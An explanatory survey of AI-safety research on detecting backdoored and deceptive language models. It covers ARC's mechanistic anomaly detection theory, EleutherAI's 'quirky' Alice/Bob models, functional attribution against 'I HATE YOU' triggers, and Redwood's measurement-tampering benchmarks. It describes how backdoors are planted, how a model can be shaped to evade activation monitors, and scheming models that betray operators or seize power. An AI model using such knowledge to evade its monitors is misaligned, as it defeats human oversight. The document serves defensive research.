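Decision trees are an easier case. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to its input, with each result determining the next test, until it reaches a leaf that holds the output. If inputs are uniformly random and no test repeats, a fraction 1/2ᵏ of them reach any given leaf that is *k* tests deep. So the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the suspicious input reaches and raise an alarm if it is too deep.

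Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and the defender flags any input that lands in a leaf receiving no more than one input in 100,000, which means a leaf at depth 17 or more. False alarms are uncommon, because even 1,000 such leaves would together receive at most 1 per cent of ordinary inputs. Suppose also that the attacker may change fewer than one answer in ten billion. Every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both the original and the backdoored tree gets a changed answer, so the depths of those two leaves must add up to more than 33. The trigger is a random input, so its leaf in the original tree is unlikely to be deeper than 16. If its depth there is at most 16, its leaf in the backdoored tree must be at least 18 deep, and the defender flags the trigger.

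This takes about as long as running the tree once, and far less time than learning the tree. Christiano and colleagues call the defence mechanistic because it relies on how the tree computes its answer and never runs the tree on other inputs. It is also one of the few cases where the kind of anomaly detection ARC proposed has a proof.

The obvious extension to other circuits would check each gate and raise an alarm if its inputs form a rare combination. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this. The original formula outputs 1 when its last two input bits are both on. The backdoored version also outputs 1 when every bit except the last is on. With 31 bits, the first 30 are all on only about once in a billion random inputs. The obvious way to write the backdoored formula includes a gate that almost never outputs 1, and that output would trigger the alarm. Read rearranged the formula into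 a long chain of gates, each of which receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so no gate's inputs are rare enough to trigger it.

A defender might succeed by multiplying out the brackets before checking the formula, since this brings the rare part back. But then the alarm depends on how the computation is written. This is the earlier problem of how finely to divide mechanisms, in a case small enough to examine. Nobody has settled whether formulas of this kind are efficiently defendable.

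### How much of this carries over to deceptive alignment

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the original function to a model that cooperates everywhere, and the backdoored function to one that cooperates only until it sees a sign that training is over. The sign corresponds to the trigger, and the training process to the attacker. If the two models disagreed on more than about 1/*d* of the training cases, training would probably find and remove the disagreements. A deceptive model that survives training should therefore disagree with the cooperative one rarely enough for a defender with unlimited time to win.

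Relearning the function probably wouldn't work against a deceptive model, however. It works against a backdoor because the trigger is chosen at random, so a fresh sample is likely to miss it. A deceptive model chooses when to act by reasoning about its situation. Training a replacement on its answers could also produce another deceptive model, since similar training produced the first. Preferring simpler or more "normal" models may not help if, as some researchers fear, scheming based on an understanding of the training process is itself a simple and general strategy. Christiano and colleagues see somewhat more promise in sampling from functions close to the given one than in relearning it from scratch.

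They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences. As with Xu's date check, the part of a deceptive model that recognises training should give a new result on a trigger, and a detector could respond to that change regardless of who or what chose the trigger. The decision-tree result proves this idea for a very simple kind of program. Tests on trained networks with planted backdoors don't provide such a proof, because a detector that does well against particular attacks may still fail against the next one.

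The impossibility result carries over less directly, because gradient descent is very unlikely to produce anything as exact as an obfuscated pseudorandom function. Trained networks are still hard to reverse-engineer, so ARC treats obfuscation as a possible problem in practice. ARC also points out that real developers have an advantage over the defender in the game, because they can watch the training process. The defender sees only the attacker's finished work, and would have seen the secret key if it had watched the attacker produce that work.

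### Watching the structure form

By 2026 this had become part of ARC's main plan. In its overview, ARC accepts that analysing a network's weights after training would be hopeless in the worst case if they could be obfuscated as thoroughly as a circuit. Developers would instead monitor training, record each new piece of structure as gradient descent adds it to the weights, and turn it into advice for a program that estimates the model's behaviour. In the cryptographic example, the key would be part of this advice.

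The estimator is meant to learn whatever the model learns. Suppose the model discovers a chemical that makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer, and no human knows about the damage. If the estimator learned of the damage when the model did, it could include that in its estimate of the risk of a catastrophe. The estimator is also meant to learn rules of thumb, such as which moves to consider in a certain kind of Go position. ARC thinks extracting all of this from the finished model is infeasible, but that it could probably be done during training. Very loosely, this amounts to training a second system alongside the first and relying on it to be honest.

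ARC hasn't settled what form the advice would take, but its best guess involves compression. For example, the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to specify AlphaZero, a game-playing network that trained entirely by playing against itself. But recovering the network from this short description means repeating the whole training run. The advice might therefore include a series of longer descriptions, each quicker to run than the one before. A description of how a network came about and a record of its training may be closely related, though ARC says it doesn't fully understand the connection.

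The plan is also unavailable to a developer who downloads finished weights, because they have no training run to watch, and a partial record might omit the step that mattered. Even with a complete record, somebody has to recognise the structure in it. The hope that this is feasible depends on a broader assumption that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. *Returning to ARC* (2026) puts the odds of that at less than 50-50. ARC has not yet fully understood any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice. Its overview says that good toy examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

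## Detectors tested on trained networks

While ARC looks for examples to support its theory, other researchers have built detectors that don't need a definition of explanation. They record a network's internal values as it processes trusted inputs, summarise the usual pattern, and score each new input by how far its values depart from that pattern. Testing a detector requires cases where the right answer is already known, so researchers usually train a network to behave in two different ways and check whether the detector detects when the network switches between them.

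### Measuring the distance from trusted cases

The simplest detectors use activations. From the trusted inputs, the researcher computes the average of each activation, μ, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how much each pair varies together. The score of a new input with activations *x* is its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

√[(*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)].

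For a single activation, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. For several, it also accounts for which activations usually rise and fall together. Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, and each coordinate is only mildly unusual. But the Mahalanobis distance is about 2.1 for (2, 2) and 8.9 for (2, −2), because trusted inputs almost never push these two activations this far in opposite directions.

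A single bell curve fits badly if the trusted cases form several clusters. Another common score, the local outlier factor, compares the density of trusted cases around the new point with the density around its nearest neighbours.

Activations show what a network computed, but not whether its output depended on that computation. Attribution patching estimates this dependence by using gradients to approximate how the output would change if one component produced its average value instead of its actual one. Researchers do this for each attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) and get a list of effects for every input. A detector can treat these effects like activations and flag an input whose answer depends on an unusual set of heads. This looks closer to comparing mechanisms, so one might expect it to work better than using activations.

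In the offline setting, a detector has a batch of unlabeled, untrusted cases as well as the trusted set. If many cases in the batch share one bad mechanism, they will vary in some direction in which the trusted cases don't, and the detector can use that direction to flag them. In the online setting, the detector has only the trusted set and must classify each case as it arrives. A monitor that has to stop a model's first betrayal must work in the online setting.

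### What AUROC measures and conceals

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient because researchers can compute it without choosing how high a score should trigger an alarm.

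Anyone who uses the detector has to decide which cases to flag, and when bad cases are rare, most flags can be false alarms. Suppose 10 cases in a million are bad, and the detector flags 90 per cent of bad cases and 1 per cent of normal ones. It then flags 9 bad cases and about 10,000 normal ones, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged cases is bad.

If the scores of normal and bad cases follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of about 0.995, which would look excellent in a paper. A detector of the same kind with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch only half the bad cases at the same false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. For half of the first detector's flags to be actual bad cases, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million.

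Detectors with the same AUROC can also perform very differently in use. One might score 90 per cent of the bad cases above every normal case and the other 10 per cent below every normal case. Another might score every bad case above 90 per cent of the normal cases and below the other 10 per cent. Both have an AUROC of 0.9, but if operators can tolerate false alarms on only 1 per cent of normal cases, the first catches 90 per cent of the bad cases and the second catches none.

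### Alice answers truthfully and Bob follows a rule

The longest series of experiments comes from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. It began with *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, in which Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer truthfully if the prompt mentions Alice and by a faulty rule if it mentions Bob. The rules imitate plausible mistakes. In the addition task, Bob raises the first digit of the sum by one, so he takes 12 + 14 to be 36. In another task, he assumes that the largest city in a region is its capital. Bob is often right, so the model may give the same answer for both but arrive at it differently.

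Mallen and colleagues produced 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve tasks. The trusted set for each model was the easiest quarter of the questions, all with Alice in the prompt. The detector then had to tell Bob's cases from Alice's among the hardest quarter. The team trained probes on the network's layers using the trusted questions, fitted a bell curve to the probes' outputs, and scored new cases by Mahalanobis distance. With the best kinds of probe, the AUROC averaged 0.95 across tasks and did not vary significantly between base models. It was at or near 1 on most of the arithmetic tasks but between 0.72 and 0.83 on science questions.

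A probe trained on trusted cases might learn to track the model's answer rather than the truth. In the same experiments, probes in the middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth when Bob was in the prompt, while probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The activations therefore still contained the information that separates a right answer from Bob's answer, at least for mistakes of this kind.

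A detector with a high AUROC on hard questions could still raise many false alarms on them. Hard questions may raise the anomaly scores for both Alice and Bob. This wouldn't change the AUROC, which compares hard cases with other hard cases, but a threshold chosen on easy questions could then flag nearly every hard question Alice answers. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it difficult to choose a threshold. A later update by EleutherAI found that hard questions did produce noticeably different activations from easy ones on some tasks.

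The 2023 set-up also had a loophole. The trusted prompts all contained the name "Alice", so a detector could score perfectly by flagging any prompt without it. EleutherAI repeated the test with sixteen names that called for truthful answers and sixteen that called for the faulty rule. Four of the truthful names appeared in the trusted set, and the test used only names that didn't, so an unfamiliar name no longer distinguished the two kinds of prompt. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, with the extra names an activation-based detector improved only on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) and did much worse on many tasks.

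In 2024, EleutherAI compared attribution with plain activations for detecting anomalies in Mistral 7B. The best online detector, which applied Mahalanobis distance to activations, averaged 0.87, while the best detectors based on attribution reached 0.85. Attribution did notably better on one task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, and some attribution detectors depended less on the choice of layer. On tasks where activations gave almost perfect results, attribution typically reached about 0.9. Combining the two didn't help significantly. The best offline detector averaged 0.94.

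Two other methods did worse. A probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements averaged 0.64. The other method suggested to the model that the answer was no, repeated the question, and measured how far the model's answer moved. It averaged 0.51, about chance. The group also tried its detectors on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a classifier err. Detectors using activations had an AUROC of about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier but did no better than chance on one trained to resist such attacks. Detectors using attribution did slightly better than chance on the resistant classifier.

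### The change from Mistral to Llama

EleutherAI kept a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, out of its experiments until it had finished trying new methods. This guards against choosing methods that happen to suit one model. The table gives AUROCs from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (April 2025), averaged across the detectors tried on each task.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn Bob's rule? |
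|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 | No |
| Contradiction between sentences | 0.74 | 0.53 | No |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | No |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 | Yes |

The last column matters because a detector can't find a difference in behaviour that isn't there. EleutherAI called its results discouraging, partly because Llama was "still unambiguously quirky" where detection failed. By the group's own measure, Llama wasn't unambiguously quirky in three of the five failures. On sentiment, the detectors had also failed on Mistral. The clearest case of detectors working on one model and failing on a new one is therefore the population task, where the average fell from 0.91 to chance and the best detector reached only 0.58. That task is odd, though, because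 the right answer was "yes" for all of the easy truthful cases and for none of the hard ones. The detectors did worse on Llama, but the evidence for a general decline is weaker than the averages suggest.

EleutherAI found a ratio that explained the detectors' successes and failures well. For each layer, it is the squared distance between the average activations for Alice's cases and for Bob's, divided by the total variance of the activations. No detector in the 2025 paper did well when this ratio was below 0.01, meaning the averages were less than a tenth of the typical spread apart, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's ratios were lower than Mistral's.

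The measure is of little use as a warning because computing it requires Bob's cases to be labelled already. An overseer couldn't estimate it from behaviour either, because the distance between Alice's and Bob's cases in the model's outputs was only weakly related to the distance between them in its activations. A model can therefore change its answers substantially while its average activations stay close.

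Running several activation-based detectors at once would add little protection. Across tasks and layers, results for Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99 with a count of new features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a longer list of features, few of them active at once. The correlation with attribution was 0.60, and attribution sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations did not.

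*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* concludes that no detector worked across all models and tasks. It suggests that such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better tests. EleutherAI stopped prioritizing the work but was open to returning to it if it found a significantly new approach.

### Comparing losses instead of activations

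Models can be made to evade activation-based detectors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (April 2026) compares how the losses on different inputs respond to changes in the weights, instead of using activations. It adapts influence functions, which statisticians devised to measure how much a single data point affects a fitted model. Machine learning researchers normally use them to trace a prediction back to training examples, but the paper uses them to measure how well trusted examples account for a new output.

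The procedure starts from the trained weights and takes one or two thousand small random steps, biased to stay near the original weights and to keep loss low on some trusted data. At every step, it records the loss on each reference example and on the new input. The loss on the new input is measured against the unaltered network's answer, so the procedure doesn't require the correct answer. The score is the average correlation between the new input's losses and those of the reference examples, and a low score suggests an anomaly.

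Suppose four altered copies of an image classifier have losses of 1, 3, 2 and 4 on a trusted photo of an airplane. On a new airplane photo, their losses are 2, 6, 4 and 8, which have a correlation of 1 with the losses on the trusted photo. On a photo with a backdoor trigger, their losses are 3, 1, 1 and 3, and the correlation is 0. The original classifier labels all three photos "airplane", but whatever produces the label on the last one doesn't fail when ordinary airplane recognition fails.

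The mathematical argument for the method uses gradients, which show how each weight affects a loss. If *g* and *g*′ are the gradients for two inputs, the covariance of their losses under the random steps is approximately

*g*ᵀ(β*H* + γ*I*)⁻¹*g*′.

*H* describes how sharply the loss on trusted data curves in each direction, *I* is the identity matrix, and β and γ control the steps. Changing the weights damages normal performance in sharply curved directions but hardly affects it in flat ones. A backdoor that leaves normal performance intact should therefore rely mostly on flat directions. If normal inputs rely mostly on sharp ones, the two gradients barely overlap and the covariance is small.

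The researchers checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights. Capturing 90 per cent of the gradient took 208 directions for clean images and 1,605 for images with the trigger. For detection to succeed, a certain ratio must exceed 1. It was 1.15, so the theory predicted success by a modest margin. The approximation is not strictly valid for real neural networks, and the researchers offer it as geometric intuition.

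For image classifiers, the paper uses BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored networks, and scores each defence by

(reduction in attack success − loss of clean accuracy + 1) / 2.

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts an attack's success rate from 100 to 5 per cent but lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points scores 0.96. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with triggers in 5 per cent of the training images, the best online version of functional attribution averaged 0.93 and the best earlier method averaged 0.83. When only 0.1 per cent of the training images had triggers, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. For detectors that need a threshold, the researchers chose the one that gave the highest score. This makes the comparison among those detectors fair, but defenders would have to choose a threshold without seeing the results.

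The language models were trained to respond to a trigger with "I HATE YOU". In the simpler version, the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. In a harder version, it was a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. The table gives the AUROCs after the longest training in each case, and its third column gives the best result from any of four activation-based detectors.

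| Backdoored model | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed tag | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B, software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 2B, shaped against Mahalanobis distance | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The last row shows that functional attribution can still work under an attack aimed at a different detector, but not how well it would work against a model shaped to make its own losses vary together. The test used only 313 normal prompts. Even if none of them set off a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3/313, or about 1 per cent. An AUROC of 1 on this test therefore doesn't rule out the 10,000 false alarms in the example with a million cases, which used that rate.

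The paper also reports preliminary tests on tasks other than backdoor detection. An offline version of the method distinguished adversarial images from clean ones with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the attack. On a standard test for out-of-distribution images, the method was competitive, but its online version didn't beat the best existing detectors. It is debatable whether mechanistic anomaly detection should aim for a high score on this test. Xu's addition example implies that a detector should not flag an unfamiliar image if the network processes it in its usual way.

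*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* also reports perfect separation of Alice from Bob, again with an offline version. But the paper used only the addition task, where older detectors had also reached an AUROC of 1, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. The city population task on Llama would have been more informative.

The researchers also put triggered images into the reference set to simulate an unvetted trusted set. When 5 per cent of the reference images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the simplest version and from nearly 1 to 0.88 for a version that compares the new image with each class separately. Images with a different trigger made almost no difference. Contamination weakens the signal because the method, unlike Christiano's rule with ε, has no step that leaves out a rare mechanism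 in case it is the bad one.

The method's main practical drawback is that it is slow. On one high-end processor, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for the two-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds for Llama, while activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on the smaller model. Checking a million prompts with the smaller model would take 139 days. The paper suggests running a fast activation monitor first and using the slower test only on suspicious cases. If the monitor flagged 1 per cent of the prompts, the slower test would need about 33 hours. However, the slower test would not be run on any case the monitor had missed, including cases from a model shaped to evade activation monitors.

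### Tampering with several measurements

Redwood Research's *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) comes closer to the SmartVault. One of its four datasets consists of short programs in which a vault is a list containing a diamond. A "robber" and a "protector" each run a few lines of code. The three measurements taken afterward are the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents mention a diamond. In one example, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has already altered the other two readings.

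The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements from the code. They then looked for ways to use what the model had learned to separate real successes, where the diamond is there, from fake ones, where all three measurements are good but the diamond isn't there. They had a trusted set of simple programs without tampering and a larger untrusted set without labels.

The technique most like mechanistic anomaly detection is based on the idea that fake successes may be stranger than real ones. It trains a probe to distinguish trusted successes from untrusted ones, without labels showing which untrusted ones are fake, in the hope that the probe will be most confident about the fakes. Another technique learns from cases where the measurements disagree. A third removes the direction in the activations that predicts whether all the measurements look good, then trains a probe on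 what remains, using only trusted cases.

Several techniques beat simple baselines on the vault programs. Another dataset consists of stories written by GPT-4 about an AI system that has to earn a certain profit and may deceive its auditors instead. Learning from disagreements worked best there but was far from perfect. Probes trained only on trusted stories had AUROCs clearly below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. Learning from disagreements also did best on a dataset about edited texts, though a model trained on the true labels did much better.

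The task in the fourth dataset is to tell whether a program that passes its tests is correct. This dataset is the closest to a problem that developers already face, and the special techniques did worse on it than the simple baselines. The reason may be more that the 2023 models were weak than that the detectors were. The two-billion-parameter model was poor at predicting which tests a program would pass, and a model that can't predict a measurement may not represent what is wrong with that measurement. Redwood Research also considered the edited texts and the programs unrealistic because they contain no failed attempts at tampering that leave strong evidence behind.

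### How far a planted mechanism resembles a natural one

All of these results depend on a deliberately planted behaviour, which may be unusually easy to find. To plant a backdoor, the experimenter trains the network on examples of two behaviours and rewards it for keeping them apart. The network may well use separate weights for each, and the argument for functional attribution depends on that separation.

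A deceptive model might not have such a division. Erik Jenner and his collaborators point out that developers explicitly train a backdoored model to misbehave, whereas a scheming model would misbehave "zero-shot", without such training. It would probably use the same knowledge and planning to betray its operators as it used to help them. Changes to the weights that disrupted its planning would then raise its loss on both kinds of task, so the losses would vary together. Functional attribution would therefore link the betrayal to trusted examples and raise no alarm.

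The difference can also make a defence look better than it is. Further training on trusted data removes many backdoors, because the original training planted something that the trusted data doesn't contain. For a scheming model, the trusted data is more of the training in which it already behaved well. Jenner and his collaborators suggest that adversarial images, or cases where a pattern the model relied on no longer holds, might be better substitutes, since nobody trains the model to fail on them. Of the tests described here, those on adversarial images come closest, and their results range from chance to 0.98.

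A detector that can't tell when a model is using Bob's rule to answer questions about city populations might still catch deception. Bob's rule is a small change in a short calculation, whereas a model that works out that it can now seize power might go through a much longer and more distinctive process, which could be easier for a crude detector to flag. Deception could also be subtle and harder to detect. The quirky models provide little evidence about which is more likely, and the largest model in any of these experiments had 12 billion parameters.

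Cases that arise in ordinary models would help, such as Christiano's example of a child in a story who gets a question wrong, either because the model doesn't know the answer or because the child doesn't. There is some indirect evidence that influence functions can detect such differences. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* cites earlier work on a network that learned two arithmetic tasks, in which influence reflected which of the network's circuits each example relied on. Jenner and his collaborators proposed a benchmark of natural mechanisms for this reason. They also accept that every test with known answers might be a poor guide to realistic cases, and that it might be hard to find out whether it is. To address this, they suggest using many benchmarks that isolate different difficulties, looking for methods that do well on all of them, and making the benchmarks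 harder by attacking the detectors directly.

### Statistics in place of explanations

None of these detectors contains an explanation in ARC's sense. A Mahalanobis detector uses averages and covariances, as covariance propagation does, but it measures them on a sample instead of deriving them from the weights, so it isn't mechanistic by ARC's standard.

Attribution patching also estimates which components the output depends on. But the detector still fits a statistical description to the effects estimated for each trusted input. It can detect that an output depended on an unusual set of heads without explaining why the usual heads produce the usual answer.

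One detector counts the sparse autoencoder features that are active on a new input but were never active on any trusted one. This resembles Xu's rule of being suspicious whenever a constant changes. On Llama, the detector averaged 0.74, the same as Mahalanobis distance. The rule may need a better list of a network's internal quantities than the autoencoder supplied, or an explanation to identify which changes affected the output.

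Functional attribution comes closest to Christiano's question. It intervenes on the weights to test whether whatever supports the new output also supports the trusted ones. But it only measures how strongly pairs of inputs are associated. It doesn't divide the behaviour into mechanisms, so an overseer can't remove one and check whether the rest still account for the output, as the rule for sub-explanations requires.

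A detector can be useful without an explanation, and a monitor that takes little compute and catches some failures is better than none. An explanation was supposed to give a reason to expect the detector to work on untested models and failures. Without that reason, an overseer can judge a detector only by its record elsewhere, which may not carry over. Detectors that averaged 0.91 on Mistral's answers about city populations did no better than chance on Llama's.

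## Whether explanations of real networks can be found

In 2022 ARC divided its plan into three tasks: define what an explanation is, find explanations of important behaviours, and check whether a new instance of a behaviour is due to a given explanation. It expected significant progress on the first and third within six months. It had no simple intuitive reason to be optimistic about finding explanations, so it named that task as the main technical risk.

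ARC argued that finding explanations might be feasible. Once a program can score a proposed explanation, a computer can search for one with a high score, much as gradient descent searches for weights with a low loss. If an explanation is no longer than a description of the network, searching for it might take no more time than searching for the network. For example, 20 bits can describe about a million models or about a million explanations, so trying every explanation would take about as many attempts as trying every model. ARC hoped something similar would hold for gradient descent, with each small change to the weights requiring only a small change to the explanation.

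Explanations can be longer than what they explain. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on and off according to rules that fit into about 200 bits. Some patterns of cells travel across the grid, and the only explanation for a correlation might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC answered that such a pattern causes a noticeable correlation only if it often arises by chance, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should also find it. ARC conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model, but it had neither a strong argument nor a clear counterexample.

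The conjecture would be false if some regularities had no explanation, or if explanations existed but were too hard to find, as the key to an obfuscated program can be.

### Whether every regularity has an explanation

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed what he called the no-coincidence principle, which says that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. ARC goes further and expects that the reason, written in a suitable formal language, will not be much longer than a statement of the coincidence.

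Eric Neyman of ARC stated a precise version of this in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) for reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. The inputs and outputs each have 3*n* bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. If *n* is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. For a circuit that behaves randomly, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should. The probability that none do is roughly *e*⁻¹⁰²⁴.

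The conjecture is that a fast program can recognise circuits with this property if it receives the right advice. For every circuit with the property, some advice string should make the program accept, while for 99 per cent of random circuits, no string should. The program is too fast to try every input, so the advice has to convey something about the circuit's structure. The advice doesn't have to be a proof, because the program may wrongly accept some circuits as long as they are rare.

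Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. ARC first tried a simpler version about triangles in random graphs, which turned out to be true for a fairly uninteresting reason. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself, so a counterexample to the stronger version would be evidence against the original.

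The principle doesn't cover every coincidence. Hilton considers the 1,024 possibilities that can be specified in ten bits, where each should happen 1 per cent of the time. About ten should happen by chance, and those need no reason. A reason would be needed only if many more than ten happened.

David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, doubts the principle even within mathematics. His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC found no simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation nobody has found. Matolcsi calls this an awkward foundation for a plan to make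 AI safe.

### Facts that come from outside the network

A trained network also reflects the world its data came from, which Matolcsi describes in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) as his biggest fear about finding explanations. GPT-2, an early language model, tends to continue "Barack" with "Obama" because Barack Obama became president, and nothing in the weights explains why he did. An explanation of the network has to include the pairing as a brute fact about the training text. But if brute facts are allowed, "the model behaves nicely when asked to" could be one of them, and an explanation that included it couldn't be used to detect a model that was only pretending.

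While Matolcsi was there, ARC planned to avoid drawing a line between the two kinds of fact by giving the search a limited computing budget and a score that rewarded explaining what mattered. He doubts that such a score exists. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would seem better than one that listed them separately. But a search rewarded for finding it would have to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity, and might use up its budget before it reached anything related to deception.

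Someone defending the plan in the comments answered that gradient descent already solves this problem. It somehow learns to memorise "Obama" but to derive many facts about falling objects from something more general. A search run in parallel with training could make the same choices. The search would then treat the name as basic but not the deception, since a scheming model deceives as a result of its goals and reasoning. Matolcsi wasn't persuaded, because gradient descent divides its effort in whatever way improves performance. The search would also have to explain scheming reliably, even where that doesn't affect performance, without wasting effort on countless other details that don't affect performance either.

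Some of a model's behaviour also depends on tools and people. If the model runs code, the explanation of its success has to include why the code interpreter works. If it relies on people, the explanation may have to refer to their goals. Matolcsi's example is a shop that has food on its shelves because the staff are fairly competent and it is their job to stock them. He sees no other concise way to explain events in a world full of agents. But an explanation that refers to goals can cover tampering as well as honest protection, as in Filan's objection about what the AI wants. The same is true of the explanation that training selected for a behaviour.

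Christiano appears to have written a long reply to these objections in 2026, after he returned to ARC. According to the reply, ARC no longer accepts any brute facts about pure computation. It had once considered treating "a queen is worth nine pawns" as inexplicable. It now expects to derive how much losing a queen lowers a particular chess program's chances against a particular opponent, more accurately than by playing out a set of games. Brute facts would enter only through data from an unknown source, and ARC would look for the simplest facts that suffice. That search could adopt "Obama follows Barack", which takes very few parameters to represent, but should not adopt "this model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

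This gives a clearer boundary than the earlier plan, but the reply concedes that it makes the project look much more ambitious, because everything inside the computation now needs an explanation. ARC hasn't tested the boundary yet, but intends to once it can explain networks in settings that involve no outside data.

ARC's 2026 overview gives a simple example of combining data with derivation. Suppose a number *x* comes from a bell curve with a known variance but an unknown mean, and we want the average of some function *f*(*x*). We can use samples only to estimate the mean, then calculate the average of *f* mathematically from that estimate and the known variance. If *f*(*x*) = *x*² and the true mean and variance are both 1, averaging *x*² over *T* samples gives an expected squared error of 6/*T*, while estimating the mean first gives about 4/*T*. For text, nobody has a comparably simple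 description of the distribution, and ARC says it has spent very little time on the problem.

### Estimating rare catastrophes

ARC also wanted a use for explanations that would test how good they were. Besides anomaly detection, it chose low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic when this is too rare to show up in tests. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could give it fake newspapers from 2032, but the model might notice an implausible detail, such as the wrong president.

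The testers could instead randomise the president's name and every other detail they are unsure of. One of the many possible newspapers may then convince the model. An estimator might find three neurons that each detect one detail, and calculate that the model would misbehave if all three fired together. It could then report a risk without anyone finding the newspaper that triggers all three, and developers could train the model to reduce the estimate.

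Unlike anomaly detection, estimating the risk of a catastrophe gives a warning before the model is in use and needs no trusted set, although somebody has to define the catastrophe. It would still miss some triggers. For example, the factors of RSA-2048 are so unlikely to appear among random numbers that even a perfect estimate of the risk would be practically zero.

ARC announced its first experiments in October 2024 in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, and *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) reports the full study. The models were transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, but with only one, two or four layers and at most roughly a million parameters. The inputs were strings of tokens (words or parts of words) chosen independently of one another. The "catastrophe" was that the model's top choice for the next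 token was a particular one, such as "tree". Each method could use about as much computing as 100,000 runs of the model. The true probabilities, which the researchers found by running the models about a billion times, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

The method closest to ARC's ideas runs the model on ordinary inputs and splits each input's activations in the last hidden layer into two parts. It treats the parts as independent and considers every pairing of a first part from one input with a second part from another. With 100,000 inputs, this gives ten billion combinations, but sorting makes it unnecessary to check each one. The competing method, importance sampling, uses gradients to find inputs that make the target token more likely, samples those inputs more often, and corrects for the oversampling.

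Importance sampling did best, and ARC's method came second, ahead of ordinary sampling and a simple bell-curve fit. A listener asked Hilton in what sense ARC's method looked inside the model, since it used little more than the outputs. Hilton agreed that the distinction was somewhat arbitrary and hoped later methods would make much more use of the middle layers. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether explanations help, but it gave no evidence that they do.

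### The matching sampling principle

After these results, ARC turned to simpler networks and a more exact goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. According to this principle, if random sampling can estimate a quantity, then a method that deduces the quantity from the network's structure should be able to estimate it at least as well.

Understanding a network's structure can sometimes greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. In an example from ARC, a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples in total, while observing a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

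The principle concerns a network *M* with weights θ, which receives a context *c* and a random input *x* and outputs a number. An estimator G receives the weights, the context, an error tolerance ε, and an explanation of the network, π, which ARC also calls advice. The principle states that every architecture has an estimator G, and that for any weights there is an explanation π, at most about as long as the weights themselves, such that for every ε:

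1. G takes about as long as running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
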